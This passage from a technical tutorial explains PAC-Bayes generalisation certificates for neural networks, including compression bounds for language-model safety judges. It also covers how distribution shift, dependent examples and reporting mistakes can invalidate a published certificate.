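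The full network can misclassify an image only if the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong, that classifier disagrees with the fold network, or the fold network disagrees with the full network. The full network's error is therefore at most the sum of the bounds on the probabilities of these three events.

For ResNet-50, the certificate was 12.4% on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 4.3%, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, with a test error of 19.4%. Both certificates depend on held-out labelled folds and unlabelled test images, so they don't show that training data alone can certify a network this well. Göring and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 certificate as the first non-vacuous one they know of for a network trained from scratch without modification. Lotfi and colleagues had already reached 44.4%, but with a compressed network and a data-learned prior.

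Adding the three bounds can count the same difficult image several times. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had a test error of 37.1% on CIFAR-100. Its three bounds were 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%, which add up to a useless 99.3%.

The nearest-neighbour classifier makes the certificate looser than necessary. The held-out fold is labelled, so we could count the fold network's own errors there, and the resulting bound would never be higher. The nearest-neighbour classifier is useful for diagnosis, though, because it helps distinguish a poor representation from a poor last layer. If the test images are also labelled, an ordinary test-set bound is much tighter. For ResNet-50, it would be about 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 20.1% on CIFAR-100.

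The comparison on unlabelled images is the most useful part of the method, because it can extend a test-set bound to a network retrained on all the labelled data. We measure how often the retrained network disagrees with the tested one on fresh unlabelled images, then add a bound on that rate to the test-set bound. Unlabelled images are often cheaper than labelled ones, so this may be more practical than any of the PAC-Bayes certificates here.

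### Certificates and test errors compared

The certificates from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and from García-Pérez and colleagues, as well as the MNIST test-set bound, have a total failure probability of 0.035. The rest have a total failure probability of 0.05. The test-set bounds are for ordinary networks.

| Task | Method | Data use | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected stochastic network, data-free prior (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | All training images for both training and certification | 0.316 | 0.092 |
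| MNIST | Convolutional stochastic network, data-free prior (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | Same | 0.217 | 0.051 |
| MNIST | Pruned LeNet-5 (Zhou and colleagues) | Same | 0.46 | – |
| MNIST | Compressed LeNet-5 (Lotfi and colleagues) | Same | 0.116 | – |
| MNIST | Convolutional stochastic network, data-learned prior (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | Half for the prior, half for certification | 0.016 | 0.010 |
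| MNIST | ResNet-18 (Göring and colleagues) | Held-out folds and unlabelled test images | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| MNIST | Test-set bound, fully connected network | 10,000 labelled test images | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer stochastic network, data-free prior (García-Pérez and colleagues) | All training images for both training and certification | 0.738 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed network (Lotfi and colleagues) | Same | 0.582 | – |
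| CIFAR-10 | Compressed network, pretrained start (Lotfi and colleagues) | Same, plus ImageNet for the prior | 0.351 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 15-layer stochastic network, data-learned prior (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | 70% for the prior, 30% for certification | 0.167 | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 (Göring and colleagues) | Held-out folds and unlabelled test images | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test-set bound, ResNet-50 | 10,000 labelled test images | 0.047 | 0.043 |
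| CIFAR-100 | Compressed network (Lotfi and colleagues) | All training images for both training and certification | 0.946 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Compressed network, data-learned prior (Lotfi and colleagues) | Part for the prior, the rest for certification | 0.444 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 (Göring and colleagues) | Held-out folds and unlabelled test images | 0.446 | 0.194 |
| CIFAR-100 | Test-set bound, ResNet-50 | 10,000 labelled test images | 0.201 | 0.194 |
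| ImageNet | Pruned MobileNet (Zhou and colleagues) | All training images for both training and certification | 0.965 | about 0.40 |
| ImageNet | Compressed network (Lotfi and colleagues) | Same | 0.935 | – |
| ImageNet | Compressed network, data-learned prior (Lotfi and colleagues) | Part for the prior, the rest for certification | 0.409 | – |

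## Which predictor, which data and which errors a certificate covers

The certificate of 0.0279 for the fully connected MNIST network with a data-learned prior applies to a network that redraws its weights for every image. It bounds the average error on new images from the same source as the certification sample. People usually deploy networks with fixed weights on data that change over time, and they often care more about particular errors than the average. Any of these differences can mean that the guarantee doesn't apply.

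### The mean network

The obvious network to deploy is the one with its weights fixed at the posterior means. It gives the same answer every time it sees the same input, which matters in applications like breast cancer diagnosis, an example from *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025). It is also often more accurate than a network with weights sampled from the posterior. For the data-free MNIST network, fixing the weights lowers the test error from 9.2% to 5.6%.

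The certificate doesn't cover this network, and we can't apply the theorem to it directly because a point mass on its weights has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior. An indirect argument sometimes works. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) applies the theorem to a spread-out posterior over controllers and then deploys the mean response. Because the cost is quadratic and convex, the cost of the mean response is at most the average cost over the posterior, so the certificate bounds it too. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) points out that this argument needs convexity, which typical neural networks lack.

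The mean network can compute a different function from every network the posterior samples. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w and then by v. The output equals the input when both weights are 1 or both are −1. If the posterior picks either setting with equal probability, every sampled network computes the same function. But each weight has mean zero, so the mean network outputs zero for every input. Published posteriors are single Gaussians, and their mean networks have done well in tests, but the certificate doesn't guarantee their performance.

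Unlabelled images can help certify the mean network, just as they can extend a test-set bound to a retrained network. They give a bound on how often the mean network disagrees with networks drawn from Q, which we add to the certificate for Q. For the data-free MNIST network, the error rates of the mean network and the networks drawn from Q differ by 3.6 percentage points, so their predictions must disagree on at least 3.6% of the test images. The mean network's certificate would then be about 0.35 or more, while the 10,000 labelled test images give it a bound of about 0.06.

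### Majority votes

Another deterministic predictor is the majority vote, which gives each input the label that networks drawn from Q choose most often. If the vote is wrong on some input, at least half of the networks (weighted by Q) must be wrong on it. The vote's risk is therefore at most twice the average risk:

risk of the vote ≤ 2 L(Q).

By the factor-two bound, the majority vote's error rate is at most twice that of a single randomly drawn network. The certificate of 0.0279 therefore becomes 0.0558 for the vote, and the data-free certificate of 0.3155 becomes 0.631. We can't compute a vote over infinitely many networks, but the same bound holds for a committee of, say, 101 networks drawn anew for each prediction.

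For two-class linear classifiers with Gaussian weights, the majority vote makes the same predictions as the mean classifier, because the noise is symmetric and more than half of the draws agree with the mean. John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor used this in 2002 to certify the mean classifier, but neural networks don't have this symmetry.

Voting usually lowers the error, but the bound doubles it to allow for a case where exactly half of the networks are wrong on some inputs and none are wrong on the others. A 2020 bound by Andrés Masegosa and colleagues instead uses four times the probability that two independently drawn networks are both wrong. This would give 3.4% if every image had the same 9.2% chance of being misread, but 36.8% if every network misread the same 9.2% of images. The factor-two bound gives 18.4% in both cases. Real networks tend to make errors on the same difficult inputs,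 and in the experiments of Leblanc and Germain, the 2020 bound was looser than the factor-two bound on all twelve datasets.

Their own framework starts from an exact identity. Take any single predictor h. Let e₁ be the average error of networks drawn from Q on inputs that h gets wrong, and e₀ their average error on inputs that h gets right. Then L(Q) = e₁ L(h) + e₀ (1 − L(h)), and solving for the risk of h gives

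L(h) = ( L(Q) − e₀ ) / ( e₁ − e₀ ).

For a majority vote, e₁ is at least 0.5 and e₀ is at least 0, which gives the factor-two bound again. Better lower bounds on e₁ and e₀ give a smaller factor. If three voters have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the vote is wrong only when the first voter is wrong, so e₁ is at least 0.6 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.67. With many voters, finding the best such bound on e₁ means dividing the weights into two groups that are as equal as possible. This problem is hard in theory, but existing algorithms can often solve it in practice.

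The method therefore favours votes that a few members dominate, which can make the vote less accurate. With 200 decision trees on MNIST, it gave a bound of 23.6% for a vote with a test error of 22.6%. The factor-two bound was higher, at 26.9%, but it applied to a vote with a test error of only 8.0%. On the Sensor dataset, the method improved both the bound and the test error. Its test error was 0.4%, and its bound was 1.4%, compared with 15.3% for the best earlier method.

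Leblanc and Germain leave neural networks to future work. The identity also holds for networks, but there is no list of voting weights from which to bound e₁. Estimating e₁ from data would require examples that h gets wrong, and the MNIST mean network probably makes only about 3,400 errors on the training images. With so few examples, a divergence of 8,300 nats makes the bound useless. The estimate would also be valid only for a predictor chosen before seeing the sample.

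### One network, drawn once

We can also draw one network from Q and keep it, but a certificate for L(Q) guarantees little about that network. If the average risk is at most 0.3155, Markov's inequality implies only that a single draw has a risk above 0.631 with probability at most one half.

A bound designed for single draws does much better, and its proof is short. In the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem, D(w) measured the gap between a network's sample error and its risk, and its average over the prior and all samples was at most 2√n. If we draw w from Q instead, D(w) · Q0(w)/Q(w) has an average of at most 2√n. Applying Markov's inequality to the joint draw of the sample and the network gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

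kl( L̂(w) || L(w) ) ≤ ( log( Q(w)/Q0(w) ) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The log ratio replaces the KL divergence, which is its average under Q. It varies little between draws. For the data-free MNIST network, its standard deviation should be at most about √(2 × 8,300) ≈ 129 nats if training mostly shifted the means and reduced the noise. A change of one standard deviation moves the certificate by about 0.002. Since there is only one network, we can compute its training error exactly in one pass over the data, without the 150,000 draws or the Monte Carlo margin. A typical draw would have a certificate of about 0.312, slightly below the stochastic network's 0.3155.

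We must fix in advance the rule that turns samples into posteriors, although it may search over many posteriors. We must also draw the network only once, because redrawing until one looks good changes the distribution it comes from.

*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* calls this kind of bound "disintegrated" and proposes a version that is easier to train on. It replaces the log ratio, which makes training unstable, with a Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL that gives more weight to large probability ratios. When the prior and posterior have the same noise, the resulting penalty is exactly twice the KL. If all 8,300 nats of the data-free MNIST network came from shifted means, doubling them would raise the certificate to about 0.43. With a prior learned from data and a divergence of a few dozen nats, the increase would be small.

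A single-draw bound covers one network drawn from the posterior, which always gives the same answer to the same input. However, that network's weights still contain the random noise from the draw, so it is often less accurate than the mean network.

### Quantised weights and language-model judges

Compression bounds like those of Lotfi and colleagues certify a single network with fixed weights, rather than one with random weights. The weights are rounded to a finite set of values (quantisation). Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describes how to compute such a bound from only the network's training error and the size of its stored file, whichever optimiser was used.

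Lamb and colleagues used this approach to certify judges, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They froze the weights of five existing judges, each with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained small add-ons called adaptors. Because the frozen weights don't depend on the certification sample, they can be part of the prior, and only the adaptor needs a description.

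The adaptors that gave the best certificates were extremely small. For Llama Guard 3, a judge with 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, the smallest adaptor has one trainable number per layer. At 2 bits each, these take 64 bits. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for every layer would add 512 bits, so Lamb and colleagues use one scale for all layers, for a total of 80 bits. That is about 55 nats, or 0.07 nats per example with a sample of 792. (The random seed and some bookkeeping add a few more bits.)

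The table gives the range over the five judges, with a failure probability of 0.05.

| Benchmark | Certification examples | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 |

On BeaverTails, the certificates are within about two percentage points of the test errors. Standard adaptors take between 0.8 and 28 million bits there, and their certificates are 1.000 even with 300,000 examples. But the standard adaptors are more accurate, with test errors between 0.140 and 0.146.

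Lamb and colleagues' Egida results are evidence against their claim that the method suits small safety datasets because it doesn't require holding out labelled examples. With a standard adaptor, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judge mislabelled 17 of the 196 test examples, which gives a test-set bound of about 0.15 even after a correction for choosing the best of six adaptor settings. The certificate for the same judge with the tiny adaptor is 0.361. Adding the 196 examples to the certification sample would close only a small part of this gap.

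The certificates still show that very small changes are enough to adapt a capable judge to a new set of safety rules.

### When the data change

A certificate covers only new examples from the same distribution as the certification sample. For a judge, this distribution depends on the users' prompts and on the model that answers them. Lamb and colleagues write that the guarantee for their judges would no longer hold if the answering model, the sampling settings, the system prompt or the users' prompts changed. The same judge would then need a new certificate, which takes one pass over a fresh labelled sample.

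We can calculate how much damage a change could do. The total variation distance, t, between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. "The network is wrong" is an event, so

new risk ≤ old risk + t.

With t = 0.05, the MNIST certificate of 0.0279 becomes 0.078. If 5% of a bank's forms started to come from a scanner that swaps black and white, and the network misread all of them, the risk could reach 0.95 × 0.0279 + 0.05 ≈ 0.077, which is close to this limit.

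This bound is rarely useful for images, because t can be large even when the change is harmless. If a new scanner adds one bright pixel to the corner of every image and the old one never did, then t = 1 and the bound is vacuous, although the network may classify the digits as accurately as before. We also can't estimate t reliably from samples of high-dimensional data without further assumptions.

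Other extensions need their own assumptions. If no kind of example is more than c times as likely in the new data as in the old, the new risk is at most c times the old risk, so with c = 2 the certificate becomes 0.056. If the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not, we can reweight the certification examples to match the new inputs, provided we know the weights and an upper limit on them. Unlabelled data alone are never enough, because the correct labels could change while the inputs stay the same.

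### Test sets collected again

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution can fail. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, though the classifiers that did best on the old test sets generally still did best on the new ones. They attributed the drops to slightly harder images rather than to years of research overfitting the old test sets.

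Changes of this size exceed the margins in the tightest certificates. The 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with a data-learned prior has a test error of 14.8% and a certificate of 16.7%. An increase of 3 points, the smallest that Recht and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, would take its error to 17.8%, above the certificate. The theorem would still be correct, because the new images come from a different distribution.

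Göring and colleagues report certificates on ImageNet-V2, the new ImageNet test set, and present them as an extension to distribution shift. They used DINOv2, a family of networks pretrained without labels, to represent the images, and classified each image by its nearest labelled neighbours. For one of these networks, the certificate was 23.1% on ImageNet and 43.0% on ImageNet-V2.

However, they split ImageNet-V2 itself, using 80% of the images as the labelled neighbours and computing the certificate on the other 20%. The result is an ordinary certificate for ImageNet-V2, with no shift between certification and use. Testing robustness would mean building and certifying the classifier on ImageNet and then checking it on ImageNet-V2.

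The gap between error and certificate was also wider on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, 5.5 points compared with 2.2, mostly because the certificate used fewer images. ImageNet-V2 has only 10,000 images, so its certificate used 2,000, compared with 10,000 for ImageNet. With 10,000 images for the certificate and the same error, the gap would have been about 2.6 points. Göring and colleagues instead attribute the wider gap to the harder setting.

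### When examples depend on each other

The proof needs independent examples to bound the gap for a fixed network, and many standard datasets don't quite meet this condition.

**Several examples from one source.** According to the MNIST documentation, about 250 people wrote the 60,000 training digits, or about 240 digits each. If we take these writers as given, the digits may be close to independent, and the certificate covers new digits by the same 250 people. To get a guarantee for new writers, we have to treat each writer as one example, whose loss is the average over that person's digits. The theorem still applies because this average lies between 0 and 1, but n falls from 60,000 to 250. For the data-free network, this raises K from 0.14 to 33 and makes the certificate useless.

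A test-set bound is less sensitive to this change because it has no KL term. If 250 other people wrote the test digits, the bound for an ordinary network with a 1.5% error rises from 0.019 to about 0.044. New writers seem to have little effect on the error on MNIST. The test and training digits come from different people, and the data-free network's error is 9.2% on the test digits and 9.5% on the training digits.

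The language-model judges have a similar problem, because many BeaverTails prompts have several answers. If each prompt had 20 answers, there would be only about 15,000 independent groups, and the best certificate would rise from 0.169 to about 0.20.

Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler (2020) found in *Do We Train on Test Data?* that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Duplicates can also end up on both sides of a split between the prior's data and the certification sample. If 3.3% of the certification images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the prior's data, and the network classified them all correctly from memory instead of making its usual 15% of errors, the measured error would be about half a percentage point too low.

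A popular photograph can appear twice in a random sample, so repeated images don't always violate the i.i.d. assumption. They are a problem when the collection process creates more repetition than future data will have.

Training often uses shifted or rotated copies of each image. Ten copies of each MNIST digit make 600,000 images but only 60,000 independent examples. Using n = 600,000 in the formula would cut the data-free certificate from 0.315 to about 0.15, but the result would be invalid. Averaging the loss over each image's copies and keeping n at 60,000 gives a valid certificate.

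Consecutive measurements in a time series usually resemble each other, so a year of hourly records contains far fewer than 8,760 independent examples. One remedy is to assume that this dependence fades at a known rate, a property called mixing, and to keep only widely spaced records. Keeping one record a day from 60,000 hourly records leaves 2,500. The certificate's failure probability grows by up to 2,499 times a coefficient that measures how much dependence remains after a day. To keep this increase below 0.01, the coefficient must be at most 0.000004, which is very hard to verify from the data.

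PAC-Bayes bounds for martingales allow each example to depend on earlier ones. They bound the average risk over the observed period, where the risk at each step is conditional on the examples before it. The bound applies to future data only if the process doesn't change.

### Averages, groups and single inputs

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 30% of the examples in a class that makes up a tenth of the data, and makes no errors on the other classes. Its risk is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. A classifier with a 3% certificate can therefore still have a 30% error rate on that class.

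If a group makes up a share s of the data, a certificate of c limits the error rate on that group to c/s. With c = 0.03, the limit is 6% for a group that makes up 50% of the data and 60% for one that makes up 5%. If a group makes up 3% of the data or less, the network could be wrong on every example in it without violating the certificate.

The same applies to groups that nobody has labelled. The answers in Egida come from ten language models. If each wrote a tenth of them, a judge with a certificate of 0.361 could be wrong about every answer from three of the models. The certificate also combines the two kinds of mistake a judge can make, calling unsafe answers safe and safe answers unsafe. If one answer in ten is unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe has a risk of only 0.1.

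We can certify a group separately by applying the theorem to its examples alone, which reduces n but not the divergence. For a single MNIST digit, n is about 6,000. If we split the failure probability among the ten digits and assume each has the average training error, the data-free network's certificate for each digit is about 0.84. A test-set bound is again lower. If an ordinary network misclassifies 15 of 1,000 test images of one digit, its bound for that digit is about 0.03. In both cases, we need to choose the groups before looking at the errors, or correct for the choice.

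The certificate gives no guarantee for a single input. A network with a 3% certificate might still misclassify a particular blurred digit every time.

### Attacks and predicted probabilities

An attacker can search for inputs that the network gets wrong instead of drawing them from the data distribution. These can include inputs that would almost never occur naturally, so a network with a very low risk may still be easy to fool.

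To cover attacks, we have to certify a different loss, which is 1 if any allowed change to the input makes the network wrong and 0 otherwise. The theorem applies to this loss because it is always 0 or 1, but the loss is hard to compute. An attack algorithm can miss a harmful change, so counting successful attacks can give a loss that is too low. For the certificate to be valid, we can count an example as safe only if we have proved that no allowed change to it makes the network wrong.

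A certificate can cover attacks of a kind already in the data. Egida consists of attempts to get around language models' safety training, so its certificates cover further attempts from the same distribution. They don't cover new attacks that someone designs against the judge itself.

We also can't judge from a certificate for the 0-1 loss whether to trust the network's predicted probabilities. A calibrated network is right on, for example, 80% of the inputs where it reports 80% confidence. Lamb and colleagues address this with the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is unsafe and the correct value of 0 or 1. This loss lies between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies, and the adaptor's description length stays the same.

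The Brier loss measures both calibration and how well the predictions separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The calibration part is an average squared error that can't exceed the total loss, so a Brier certificate also bounds it. This bound is weak, since even the lowest certificate on BeaverTails, 0.129, allows a root-mean-square calibration error of up to √0.129 ≈ 0.36.

A judge that gives every answer a 50% probability of being unsafe has a Brier loss of 0.25. The Brier certificates on Egida are between 0.307 and 0.337, so they don't show that the judges' probabilities are better than a constant 50%. Similarly, the data-free MNIST network's certificate for the bounded cross-entropy is 0.2033, slightly above the 0.2 it would score by giving all ten digits equal probability.

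## Mistakes that invalidate a certificate, and how to check one

We can't tell from a number like 0.0279 whether the theorem's conditions hold. Most mistakes leave out a penalty that would raise the bound, so an invalid certificate usually looks better than a valid one. To judge a certificate, we need to know how the prior was chosen and which figures went into the formula.

### Priors that have seen the certification data

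The most damaging mistake is to train the prior on the certification sample. The ordinary fully connected MNIST network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained mislabels 0.07% of its training images and 1.52% of the test images. Suppose we centre a very narrow prior on its weights, use the same distribution as the posterior, and evaluate the bound on all 60,000 training images. The divergence is then zero, and the formula gives a risk bound of 0.0016. That corresponds to about 16 errors on the 10,000 test images, but the network makes 152.

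We can catch the mistake here by comparing the certificate with the test error, but milder contamination can produce a certificate that is too low and still above the test error. It is safer to check that no example in one part of the split has a copy or near-duplicate in the other. If any do, we can remove the overlapping examples from the certification sample and recompute the bound with the smaller n.

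Pretrained weights make this harder to check, because the prior then depends on everything in the pretraining data. For example, OpenAI trained the image model CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford and colleagues searched those images for near-duplicates of images from 35 evaluation datasets and found some for 26 of them. The median overlap was 2.2%. For Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, it was 12.1%, and they estimated that this raised the measured accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, the largest effect they found.

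The effect on accuracy was small, but a prior built on CLIP would still not be independent of a certification sample from Birdsnap. Removing the overlapping images would mostly fix this. The certificate would then cover bird photographs that were not in CLIP's training data, which is usually what we want.

The certificates for language-model judges have the same weak point. Lamb and colleagues state that the frozen judge must be independent of the certification sample, but their four benchmarks are public, and the judges' developers could have trained on them. Outsiders can't rule this out without the training data. The best remedy is to certify on examples that people wrote or collected after the judge's training ended.

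### Architectures tuned on the same benchmark

Random initial weights don't make a prior fully data-free either. Researchers have spent years finding architectures that work well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same images that now serve as certification samples.

Nobody listed the candidate architectures before seeing any CIFAR-10 images, and each new design depended on how earlier ones had performed. If someone had listed a million in advance, choosing among them would add log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats to the bound's complexity term. For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with a data-learned prior and 15,000 certification images, this would raise the certificate from about 0.171 to 0.178. Without such a list, we could instead add the length of a description of the architecture in a language fixed in advance. If that took 1,000 bits, the certificate would be about 0.285.

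These figures probably overstate the actual harm, since Recht and colleagues built new test sets and found little damage from years of reusing the old ones. But that evidence is about benchmarks and isn't part of the guarantee. Only data collected after the architecture was final would remove the problem.

### Choices that nobody counted

The "run with the best certificate" in a paper usually comes from a search over prior settings as well as posterior ones. The prior settings need a union bound, which has a small but not always negligible effect on the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues justify omitting it with a calculation that assumes 30,000 certification examples, but using 70% of the CIFAR-10 training set for the prior leaves only 15,000. They searched 210 combinations of the prior's width, learning rate, momentum and dropout rate. A union bound over these combinations adds 5.3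 nats (ln 210) and raises the 15-layer network's certificate from 0.171 to 0.174.

Early stopping can hide the same kind of choice. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* describes a procedure in which the learner saves the prior network after every epoch and keeps the one that does best on the certification sample. The paper correctly counts each saved network as a separate prior. With 100 epochs, the penalty would be log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. For compression bounds, Lamb and colleagues include the choice in the description, using 3 bits to record which of six configurations they used.

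When a paper omits the correction but states how many prior settings the authors tried, a reader can add it and invert again.

A table of certificates usually gives the failure probability δ for each entry, not for the whole table. Lamb and colleagues report certificates for five judges on four benchmarks under two losses, each with δ = 0.05. That makes 40 certificates per method, of which up to two may be false on average. A reader who chose the judge beforehand can take its certificate at face value, but a reader who picks the lowest number in the table can't.

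For all 40 certificates to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, we would divide δ by 40, which adds log 40 ≈ 3.7 nats to the log(1/δ) term in each. On Egida, the smallest benchmark, this raises K by 0.0047.

Certificates for different posteriors can share one δ if they use the same prior, loss and certification sample, but we still have to divide δ′ among them.

### Numbers that do not bound the error rate

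Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a 9-layer CIFAR-10 network with f_classic, using half of the data for the prior. Its certificate is 0.117 for the bounded cross-entropy and 0.290 for the 0-1 loss. The network mislabels 25% of the test images, so it would be a mistake to read 0.117 as a bound on its error rate. If a supposed error certificate is well below the network's test error, we should first check which loss it bounds.

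A cross-entropy certificate implies only a weak bound on the error rate. When the network gives the wrong label, the correct label has a probability of at most one half. With a probability floor of 0.00001, the loss on that example is at least log 2 / log 100,000 ≈ 0.060, so the error rate is at most 16.6 times the cross-entropy certificate. For the fully connected MNIST network with a data-learned prior, the cross-entropy certificate of 0.0146 guarantees only an error rate of at most about 24%, while the direct 0-1 certificate is 2.8%. The remedy is to measure the 0-1 error on the certification sample and invert again with the same divergence.

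The floor also affects comparisons between papers. An example script in *core*, the documentation for Fortuin Lab's open-source PAC-Bayes library, uses a floor of 0.00005. The rescaled loss is then about 16% larger than with a floor of 0.00001, unless a predicted probability is low enough to reach the floor.

Reporting the value of the training objective as the certificate is a mistake. The objective may not bound the error rate, because it often contains a different loss or a reduced weight on the KL term. For the fully connected MNIST network with a data-free prior, the f_bbb objective is 0.0066 + 0.1 × 0.6857 ≈ 0.075, while the certificate is 0.552.

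A coefficient below 1 on the KL term is the clearest sign that a certificate may be invalid, unless the certificate calculation itself uses the full KL divergence.

### The Monte Carlo correction

If a paper gives δ but no δ′ and no number of weight draws, its certificate may use the average error of a few sampled networks as if it were the exact empirical risk. This mistake matters most for tight certificates. For the convolutional MNIST network with a data-learned prior, if we had only 1,000 draws with the same average error, the certificate would be 0.031 with the correction for the finite number of draws and 0.015 without it.

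The remedy is to use more draws, or a single-draw bound, which needs no extra draws. Treating an already corrected error as the raw average adds the correction twice, but this mistake is safer because it only makes the certificate looser.

Fortuin Lab's *core.bound.KLBound* is convenient for checking a certificate because it performs both inversions in the right order and returns the corrected error along with the certificate. The code uses the `loss_delta` setting as δ′, so it counts towards the total failure probability, although the library's overview describes it as a way to bound or scale the loss.

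### The wrong n after a split

After a data split, n must be the size of the certification sample everywhere in the formula, including inside the logarithm, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states.

Fortuin Lab notes that code usually takes n, the number of certification examples, from `len(bound_loader.dataset)`. This is correct if the dataset object contains only those examples. But PyTorch users often split data by keeping the full dataset and giving the loader a sampler that draws from only part of it. The same expression then returns the size of the full dataset. The average error is still correct, so the mistake is hard to notice without recomputing the certificate.

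### Recomputing published certificates

To recompute a certificate, we need the corrected sample error p, the divergence, n and δ. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues publish enough to do this, though many papers don't. The table uses their published inputs with δ = 0.025.

| Network | p | KL/n | Published certificate | Recomputed, n = certification sample | Recomputed, n = all training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
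| MNIST, fully connected, data-free prior, f_quad | 0.0951 | 0.1383 | 0.3155 | 0.3154 | 0.3154 |
| MNIST, fully connected, learned prior, f_quad | 0.0204 | 0.0010 | 0.0279 | 0.0285 | 0.0280 |
| MNIST, fully connected, learned prior, f_classic | 0.0247 | 0.0001 | 0.0284 | 0.0295 | 0.0284 |
| MNIST, convolutional, learned prior, f_quad | 0.0127 | 0.0001 | 0.0155 | 0.0162 | 0.0155 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% in the prior, f_classic | 0.1548 | 0.0003 | 0.1667 | 0.1707 | 0.1664 |

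The data-free entry is correct to within a rounding difference of 0.0001. For the learned priors, the published values match n = 60,000 on MNIST and n = 50,000 on CIFAR-10. The correct sizes are 30,000 and 15,000, because the paper states that the bound is evaluated only on examples not used for the prior.

Rounding can't explain the gap, because both certificates would be above the published figures even if the divergences were exactly zero. The convolutional network's certificate with 30,000 examples would be at least 0.0157, and the 15-layer network's certificate with 15,000 examples would be at least 0.1677.

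We can't tell from the table how the larger n got into the calculation, or whether KL/n also uses it. If KL/n does, the divergence per certification example is higher than the value in the table, and the correct certificates are also higher, at about 0.0315 instead of 0.0279 for the fully connected network with f_quad, 0.0166 for the convolutional network and 0.176 for the 15-layer one.

The corrections are small, and the published figures are probably still above the true risks. The 15-layer network's test error, for example, is 14.8%, well below the published 16.67%. But the theorem doesn't support these figures at the stated confidence. With n = 15,000 and the published inputs, it would give 0.1667 only for a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. The same is true of the convolutional network's 0.0155 with n = 30,000.

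The follow-up by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, is harder to check because it gives the size of each certification sample but reports the error only on the test set. On Spambase, with 1,840 certification examples, one network has a certificate of 0.140 and a test error of 8.2%. Putting the test error into the formula gives only 0.110. The published certificate would be right if the corrected error on the certification sample were about 10.8%, but a reader cannot confirm this.

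When the inputs are missing, two rougher checks are still possible:

- Even with no errors and no divergence, a certificate can't be below 1 − exp(−log(2√n/δ)/n). At δ = 0.025, this minimum is 0.065 for 100 examples and 0.008 for 1,000.
- With a data-learned prior, we can compute a test-set bound for the prior's mean on the certification sample. Picard-Weibel and colleagues found that published certificates usually come out close to such bounds. If a certificate is much lower, the posterior should be clearly more accurate than the prior on fresh data. If it isn't, there is probably a mistake.

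### What a published certificate must state

A reader can check a certificate if the paper gives the following:

- **The predictor.** This means the stochastic network, a single draw from it, or a compressed network with fixed weights. If the authors recommend deploying a different one, such as the mean network, they should say that the certificate doesn't cover it.
- **The loss**, including the probability floor if it is a bounded cross-entropy.
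- **The data distribution**, with the source and date of the certification sample and any reason to doubt that its examples are independent.
- **Everything that influenced the prior:** its training data, any pretrained weights and what those were trained on, and the result of a search for overlap with the certification sample.
- **The number of priors considered**, counting widths, random seeds, architectures and saved epochs, and the correction for choosing among them.
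- **The size of the certification sample**, given as a number. A percentage leaves room for the mistake in the table above.
- **The error on the certification sample**, both the raw Monte Carlo average and the corrected value, with the number of draws and δ′.
- **The divergence in nats.** A KL/n of 0.0001, rounded to four decimals, could mean anything from 1.5 to 4.5 nats with 30,000 examples. For compression bounds, the equivalent is the full length of the description in bits, including any scales and configuration choices.
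- **δ, and the number of certificates that share it.**
- **The exact bound**, including its log term, and whether the reported value comes from numerical inversion or a closed form.
- **A test-set bound for the prior's mean** on the same certification sample, if the prior is learned from data.
- **The code, the trained prior and posterior, and the indices of the split**, so that someone else can draw new weights and repeat the whole calculation.
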